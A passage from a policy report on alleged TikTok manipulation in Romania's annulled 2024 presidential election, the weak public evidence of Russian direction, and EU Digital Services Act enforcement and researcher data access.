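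Fake engagement was cheap and easy to buy. Journalists at the Czech outlet Investigace.cz paid less than €3 to a website that prosecutors had linked to the campaign, and their cat video gained 1,000 likes within ten minutes. They did not report whether TikTok then showed the video to more people, so their purchase does not show whether fake likes affect the ranking.

TikTok said it prevented or removed at least 63.8 million fake likes in Romania between September and December 2024. At the website's price of €236 for 100,000, that many would cost only about €150,000. But the total covers all fake likes in the country, including those for musicians and shops, so it does not measure support for Georgescu.

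Comments can also spread a message without affecting the ranking. Someone who sees Georgescu's name in hundreds of comments on a popular influencer's video may conclude that he has many supporters. The influencer's audience would have seen those comments even if the algorithm had ignored them. The claim that fake accounts gave Georgescu extra visibility is therefore more certain than the claim that they manipulated TikTok's ranking.

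### Whether Russia directed the campaign

The intelligence services based much of their case for Russian involvement on similarities to "Brother by Brother", a Russian campaign in Ukraine that also used small influencers. Russia had an interest in Georgescu's success because he opposed Western policy on Ukraine. On the day of the annulment, Harward (2024) judged in *Likely Kremlin-Backed Election Interference Against Romania* that Russia was probably responsible.

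The argument from similar methods weakened when journalists learned that PNL money had paid for influencers who used #echilibrusiverticalitate, which the intelligence documents had listed among the hashtags of the pro-Georgescu operation. Small influencers are also common in ordinary advertising, so their use is not distinctive of Russian operations.

Some technical evidence points weakly towards Russia. The operators of the first network registered their accounts through rambler.ru, a Russian email service, but anyone can use such a service, and their computers had IP addresses in Turkey. Mediapart reported that Romanian intelligence had traced an attack on an election map server to APT29, a Russian hacking group. That would be evidence of Russian interest in the election, but the hackers may have had no connection to the TikTok accounts.

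Dan's statements as president have varied. In September 2025 he said he did not yet have "a clear picture" of what had happened, according to Romania Insider's *President says not much clarity on Romania's cancelled presidential elections yet* (2025). He has also said a prosecutors' report finally provided solid proof of Russian involvement, and estimated that Georgescu had benefited from €20 million in undeclared money, as Dumitrescu reports in *Romania has solid proof of Russian involvement in presidential campaign, president says*.

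The €20 million figure is more than 20 times the value of the gifts prosecutors attributed to Peșchir. If it is right, most of the money came through other channels, and tracing it could do more to identify a foreign sponsor than studying the posts further. Dan promised voters a full report on the annulment but had not published it by mid-November 2026.

Lasconi, who might have gained from an accusation against her opponent, has said there is no evidence of Russian interference, according to Brussels Signal's *No evidence of Russian interference in Romania elections says liberal candidate* (2025). But her opinion is not strong evidence, because she also called Dan "the candidate of the System" and said the System had some unspecified hold over him.

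Investigators have good evidence that some accounts were linked and that Peșchir paid some of the promoters, but they have published little that connects the accounts or the payments to the Russian state. Russia may have directed them, and secret evidence may support this, but the public record does not establish it. Some commentators were much more certain. *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*, published by the Polish research institute PISM, described Georgescu's campaign as "possibly supported by Russia" and then called the case "proof" of Russia's ability and willingness to interfere.

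### Whether the campaign decided the result

The speed of Georgescu's rise is the best reason to think TikTok mattered. A poll by AtlasIntel on 15–20 November gave him 6.2%, and Viginum cited another, from 20–21 November, that gave him 10.6%. In the election a few days later, he received more than twice the second figure. INSCOP, a polling firm, found that his support was highest in the age groups that used TikTok most.

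Exposure may also change opinions of an unknown candidate more than those of a familiar one. The study of Russian posts in the 2016 American election looked for changes in opinions about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, whom almost every voter already knew. Many Romanians had not heard of Georgescu before the campaign, and a large number of videos could make him known much more easily than they could change settled opinions.

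But the polls may have missed support he already had. The two November polls were taken at almost the same time but differed by more than four points, which suggests either a very rapid rise or large errors. Young people also use TikTok more and may have had other reasons to prefer an outsider. In a 2024 survey by IRES, up to 90% of Romanians aged 18 to 35 considered politicians dishonest.

The rerun is further evidence that demand for such a candidate was real. In the annulled election, Georgescu and Simion together won about 37% of the vote. Simion alone won almost 41% in the first round of the rerun, after TikTok had removed the fake accounts. The rerun does not show what would have happened in 2024 without manipulation, because anger about the annulment may have increased his vote and some people may have discovered far-right politics through the earlier campaign.

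Even if TikTok made Georgescu famous, the fake accounts may have contributed only a small part of his fame. Testing whether they decided the result would require estimates of how many views they added and how many votes those views changed, and neither is available. Social media as a whole plausibly put him in the run-off, but there is no good evidence that the covert part of the campaign did.

### The dispute over the annulment

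Georgescu called the court's decision a "coup d'état", and Lasconi called it an "assault on democracy". Critics can point out that the judges had confirmed the result four days earlier, then cancelled millions of votes because of newly released intelligence documents, without showing that the alleged violations had changed the outcome.

In the court's defence, an election can be unfair even if nobody can calculate how many votes the unfairness changed. Georgescu declared no spending while others were paying people to promote him. The judges had very little time, because a run-off would have made any later annulment much harder. However, the PNL's influencer campaign showed that secret promotion was not limited to one side. If courts can cancel elections for undeclared promotion, many other results could be threatened.

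The legal basis for the annulment is disputed. The Green European Journal's *The Unfinished Story of Romania's Annulled Election* describes the decision as resting on intelligence about foreign interference. On 27 November 2026, Dan said the reason was opaque campaign financing and promotion and the abuse of social networks, not Russian influence (Nitu 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). Later that day he clarified that the decision was not based "directly" on Russian interference, but that this did not mean there had been no attempts (Popescu 2026, *Nicușor Dan revine „cu clarificări”*).

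Dan was responding to AUR's 432-page report criticizing the annulment, which the party had presented that week. Prosecutors are also investigating the annulment itself. They opened a case in July 2026 after receiving 600 complaints, according to *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal* (Marin, 2026).

The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's complaint in March 2025, mainly because the right to free elections he invoked applies to elections for legislatures, not presidents. Its decision therefore does not confirm the Romanian court's view of the evidence.

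### The trials of Georgescu

Georgescu now faces several criminal cases, mostly about other matters. In the most serious, prosecutors accuse him, along with the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 other people, of complicity in an attempt to overturn the constitutional order. They allege that Potra's men planned to infiltrate protests after the annulment and cause chaos. According to Agerpres' *Călin Georgescu, în fața judecătorilor* (2026), Georgescu attended a hearing on 2 December 2026, a week after moving to house arrest, and the court was due to begin hearing witnesses.

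He had been in custody since 29 September in a separate fraud case. Veridica's *Călin Georgescu, trimis în judecată în dosarul de înșelăciune* reports that prosecutors accuse him and an associate of persuading a businessman to pay €1.1 million for a supposed bank guarantee. He is also on trial for promoting Romania's interwar fascist movement.

A conviction in any of these cases would not show who ran the TikTok accounts. The alleged coup plot began after the annulment, so it cannot have been a reason for the court's decision. The case against Peșchir is more relevant to the online campaign, because it could test the evidence about payments and prosecutors' allegation that Georgescu knew of them.

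### Four phones in the 2025 rerun

Asociația pentru Tehnologie și Internet (ApTI), a Romanian digital rights group, tested what Facebook, Instagram and TikTok recommended during the rerun. It used four new audit accounts on factory-reset phones with GPS and Wi-Fi turned off. Three posed as adults and followed only the candidates' official accounts. The fourth posed as a minor and followed only educational and gaming accounts. None liked, shared or posted anything.

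EDRi's *How recommender algorithms threaten election integrity* (2026), written by ApTI, reports that the adult accounts saw about as much political content from personal accounts they did not follow as from the candidates. Political content did not decrease during the legal ban on campaigning around the vote, when it made up 80% of the posts in the minor's TikTok feed.

ApTI concluded that the platforms had overridden users' choices. That is debatable for the adult accounts, because someone who follows only presidential candidates appears to be very interested in politics. The result for the minor's account is more surprising, but it comes from one account over a short period, and its viewing time on each video could have influenced what TikTok showed next. A stronger test would use many accounts of each kind and add adult accounts that followed no politicians.

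Political content is also broader than illegal campaigning, since it can include election news or a reminder to vote. The study is a useful warning that TikTok may show minors a lot of political content during the silence period. It does not show that the feeds favoured a candidate, and it can't show what TikTok's algorithm did in 2024.

### The European Commission's case

On 17 December 2024, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections. It had already ordered TikTok to preserve data about the Romanian vote.

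The case was still open in October 2026. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that officials were still requesting large amounts of information from TikTok and that other European elections could provide further evidence (DailyBusiness.ro, *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România*, 2026). The Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its global turnover. The Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok's feed in November 2026 concerned mental health rather than elections.

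The Commission has to decide whether TikTok took adequate precautions. It does not need to prove that Russia was involved or that Georgescu would otherwise have lost. TikTok could have broken the law by failing to limit an obvious risk, even if the fake accounts changed few votes. One failure alleged in the intelligence documents is that TikTok classified Georgescu's political videos as entertainment and kept distributing them on election day. TikTok has rejected the accusations, and its defence may depend partly on whether its records show that it responded quickly after learning of the fake accounts.

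## Who can see the data

TikTok could try to estimate how many views fake accounts added to Călin Georgescu's videos, because it has records of what it showed to whom. Prosecutors could trace bank transfers that TikTok never saw. Outside researchers could read the public comments, but not the login records of the accounts that posted them.

| | Platform | Government | AI company | Outside researchers |
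|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions (what appeared on whose screen) | Yes | If it can demand them | No | Public view counts, volunteers' feeds |
| Ranking scores | Yes | If it can demand them | No | Rarely |
| Logins and devices | For its own service | With a legal order | For its own service | No |
| Content | All posts on its service | Public posts, and private ones with a legal order | Prompts and drafts | Public posts |
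| Activity across platforms | Little | Some | Some, if operators mention it | Public activity |

Only the platform can routinely measure how much reach its ranking adds, and it can run experiments on a scale that outsiders can't match. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) mentions an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, which described a control group of about 10% of users. TikTok withheld from this group some changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, so it could compare the group with everyone else.

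Governments are better placed to find out who paid for a campaign, and AI companies to see what an operator intended. Outside researchers are better placed to follow a campaign across platforms, but none of the three can see what viewers believed afterwards.

### How outside access shrank

Until at least October 2022, Twitter released the posts of influence operations it removed. Those releases have ended, so Darren Linvill had to use an archive to check X's announcement about Chinese accounts.

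Researchers also lost their main ways of collecting ordinary posts. In 2023, Twitter withdrew its free research API, which let software request posts in bulk. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

The replacements for earlier data-access tools are more expensive or more restricted. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) write in *If at first you don’t succeed* that X charges high fees for its API and that TikTok's research API is "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". Meta replaced CrowdTangle with its Content Library, which it offered only to approved academic and non-profit researchers, leaving out most newsrooms.

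Much of the research on detecting coordinated accounts still relies on data from operations that Twitter removed by 2021. Those datasets predate the language models that now write posts for fake accounts, so they are a poor test of whether a detection method would catch such accounts today.

### Substitutes and their biases

In data donation, volunteers share their data with researchers by using a browser extension or downloading their own history from the platform. They may be more interested in politics or less concerned about privacy than most users. An extension on a computer also misses what they see in a phone app, which is a serious gap for TikTok.

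Small panels are especially unreliable when a few people receive most of the propaganda. In the study of Russian posts on Twitter in 2016, 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure. If exposure were equally concentrated among the 682 French volunteers who donated their recommendations from X, about seven of them would account for 70% of it. If only three such people had volunteered instead of seven, the panel's average exposure would have been about 40% lower.

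Commercial "social listening" tools, which companies use to track mentions of their brands, can count posts on X without providing the text. Patrick Warren told Jackson and Hendrix that the study of invented stories about Volodymyr Zelensky relied mainly on such counts.

These counts are misleading if the tool misses some posts more often than others. Suppose a story makes up 8% of the posts about a politician, and the tool misses half of the posts about the story because X has suspended the accounts that posted them. The measured share would be about 4%. If the tool missed half of all posts at random, the share would still be about 8%.

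### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives regulators and researchers a legal way to obtain some of the missing data. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population.

Article 34 requires these platforms to consider the effect of their recommender systems when they assess systemic risks. The risks include coordinated inauthentic behaviour and disinformation linked to recommender systems, according to eucrim, a European law journal. Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks. Platforms must also explain their algorithms to regulators, according to EU Law Analysis (2025).

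Platforms must offer users at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as what someone will like. This feed doesn't have to be chronological, so one showing the most popular videos in a country could qualify. Comparing that feed with the usual one would measure the effect of personalisation, but not the effect of favouring popular videos.

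Article 40 covers data for researchers and has two main routes, which European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explains:

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at non-profit groups | Vetted researchers at research organisations |
| Who receives the application | The platform | A national regulator |
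| Timing | Without undue delay, and in real time if technically possible | A regulator's answer within 80 working days, unless it needs longer |

Both routes require researchers to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask only for what they need to study systemic risks in the EU. An American team studying only the US midterms would therefore struggle to qualify. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026) found that in the United States, platforms gave researchers little or no access to their new AI features, and that any access they did give was voluntary.

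The non-public data can include personalised recommendation histories and internal documents, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre. With the histories, researchers could test amplification much better than they can with audit accounts, because they could study what TikTok or X recommended to real users.

### A rejected request about Romania

Goanta and Iamnitchi were among the first to try the route for non-public data. In October 2025, their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar requested TikTok data on the 2024 Romanian election to study how hidden influencer marketing and political livestreams had affected it. They asked for posts with particular hashtags, which TikTok's research API did not reliably provide, as well as reported content, data on resharing outside TikTok, and internal moderation guidelines.

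Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides on requests for TikTok data because the company has its EU base in Ireland. A team of full-time researchers at Dutch universities applied for data, and the regulator rejected their application in February 2026 on five of seven criteria. They had not proved that they were eligible researchers because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. The regulator also wanted stronger evidence of data security and a better justification for the data and period they had requested.

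Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They had prepared a research proposal for what was really a legal procedure, and now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. This is only one case, but it suggests that the route favours large institutions and will be slow to help during an election, since eighty working days is about 16 weeks and Georgescu's campaign lasted less than two months.

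The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. The law firm Matheson reported around that time that the Irish regulator had not yet used its power to request platform data for vetted researchers. The legal right to access had therefore produced little or no data from the many large platforms based in Ireland.

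### Enforcement on public data

On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million over its blue checkmarks, its advertising repository and its treatment of researchers. It was the first fine under the DSA. Researchers could no longer collect public data independently, and X's own process for applying for access was full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The decision did not find that X's ranking favoured any politician or party.

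X has since promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data, process their applications faster and stop using its terms of service to ban them from scraping (automatically collecting data from web pages). The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the company six months from July 2026 to do this, followed by an independent audit. A board of national regulators had called the overall plan insufficient, partly because of its audit measures.

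Meta and TikTok face similar accusations. In October 2025 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that both had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Their procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). Missing data can bias a study without the researchers knowing, for example if the posts that fail to load are mostly from deleted accounts.

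Meta denied breaking the law. Preliminary findings also give companies a chance to respond before the Commission reaches a decision.

### TikTok's "rabbit holes" and X's recommender

On 6 November 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the "rabbit hole" effect of its For You feed, which repeatedly recommends similar videos to people who have engaged with a subject. The case concerns mental health and body image, not politics.

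TikTok acknowledged the problem in its own risk assessment, but rated it only as part of a broad category that also included social comparison and long periods of use (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). TikTok rated the category's risk "Medium-High" before its safety measures and "Medium" after them.

The evidence for that improvement included removals of videos that broke TikTok's rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but TikTok's main measure against rabbit holes spaces out similar videos that do not break the rules. Isola is right that the evidence does not test this measure, because removals of forbidden videos do not show how many permitted videos on the same subject a user sees in a row.

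Commission officials said they had obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system designers. They found that TikTok's efforts to vary the feed did not work, that refreshing it helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. One official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", Martin reports.

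Regulators could use similar tests to see whether a feed keeps recommending one candidate. They would find it harder to decide whether that is harmful, because someone who watches 50 videos about a candidate may want to know more before voting.

The European Commission has been investigating X's recommender since December 2023. It extended the case in January 2026, as it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The investigation now covers X's switch to a recommender based on Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a decision on the recommender.

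### What published ranking code reveals

Outsiders can use X's published code to check claims about explicit rules, such as whether the published part contains a bonus for a political party.

But most of the political effect could come from the trained model. If it predicted more replies to left-wing posts than to right-wing ones, the left-wing posts would rank higher, other things being equal. A model with the opposite predictions would rank the right-wing posts higher with the same published code.

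If outsiders had the trained model, they could give it invented posts and see which ones it ranked highest. To reproduce someone's feed, they would also need that person's history and the posts available when the feed was generated. Even then, they would need internal documents to learn why the company had chosen its formula.

EU DisinfoLab (2025) points out that without such access, descriptions of amplification rely largely on observation and inference. These methods are often enough to establish what a feed does. The Commission's TikTok case similarly relied on tests and documents, although the Commission's investigators could demand records that academics could not.

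### Objections to wider access

TikTok argues that loosening its data safeguards for researchers could conflict with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The concern is reasonable, since a list of recommended accounts can reveal a person's politics. For non-public data, regulators can require researchers to work in a secure system that they can't copy data from. This protects users but makes the results harder for other researchers to check.

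Platforms also want to protect trade secrets. Under the DSA, commercial interests do not automatically justify refusing a vetted request, but a regulator may impose stricter security to protect them.

Another objection is that openness helps manipulators. They can use published weights to guess which reactions are worth faking, and a detailed account of how a platform catches fake accounts could help them avoid detection. The Commission itself keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them. The objection is a good argument against publishing detection rules, but a weaker one against letting vetted researchers study an operation after a platform removes it.

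The US government's objection is broader. Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the fine on X as "censoring Americans", and the EU replied that the DSA has "nothing to do with censorship", according to The Regulatory Review's *The Hidden Debate Behind a €120 Million Fine* (2026). Rubio's charge doesn't fit the fine well, because none of the three violations involved failing to remove posts.

The charge is more plausible for the duty to reduce risks, because a platform that fears a large fine might demote lawful political posts. Officials stressed that the TikTok case was not about removing content, but they do want the company to recommend fewer lawful videos of certain kinds in a row. Applying the same approach to politics would require regulators to judge how much exposure to a lawful opinion is too much.

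X, its parent company and Musk challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February 2026 (Agence Europe, *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*). In September the US government asked to join the case on their side. Its public argument was mainly about jurisdiction. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) accuses the Commission of reaching beyond its territory and of wrongly holding Musk and his unrelated companies liable. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered that making such laws was the EU's "sovereign right" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). If the court annulled the fine on jurisdictional grounds alone, it would not have to decide whether X had wrongly withheld data from researchers.
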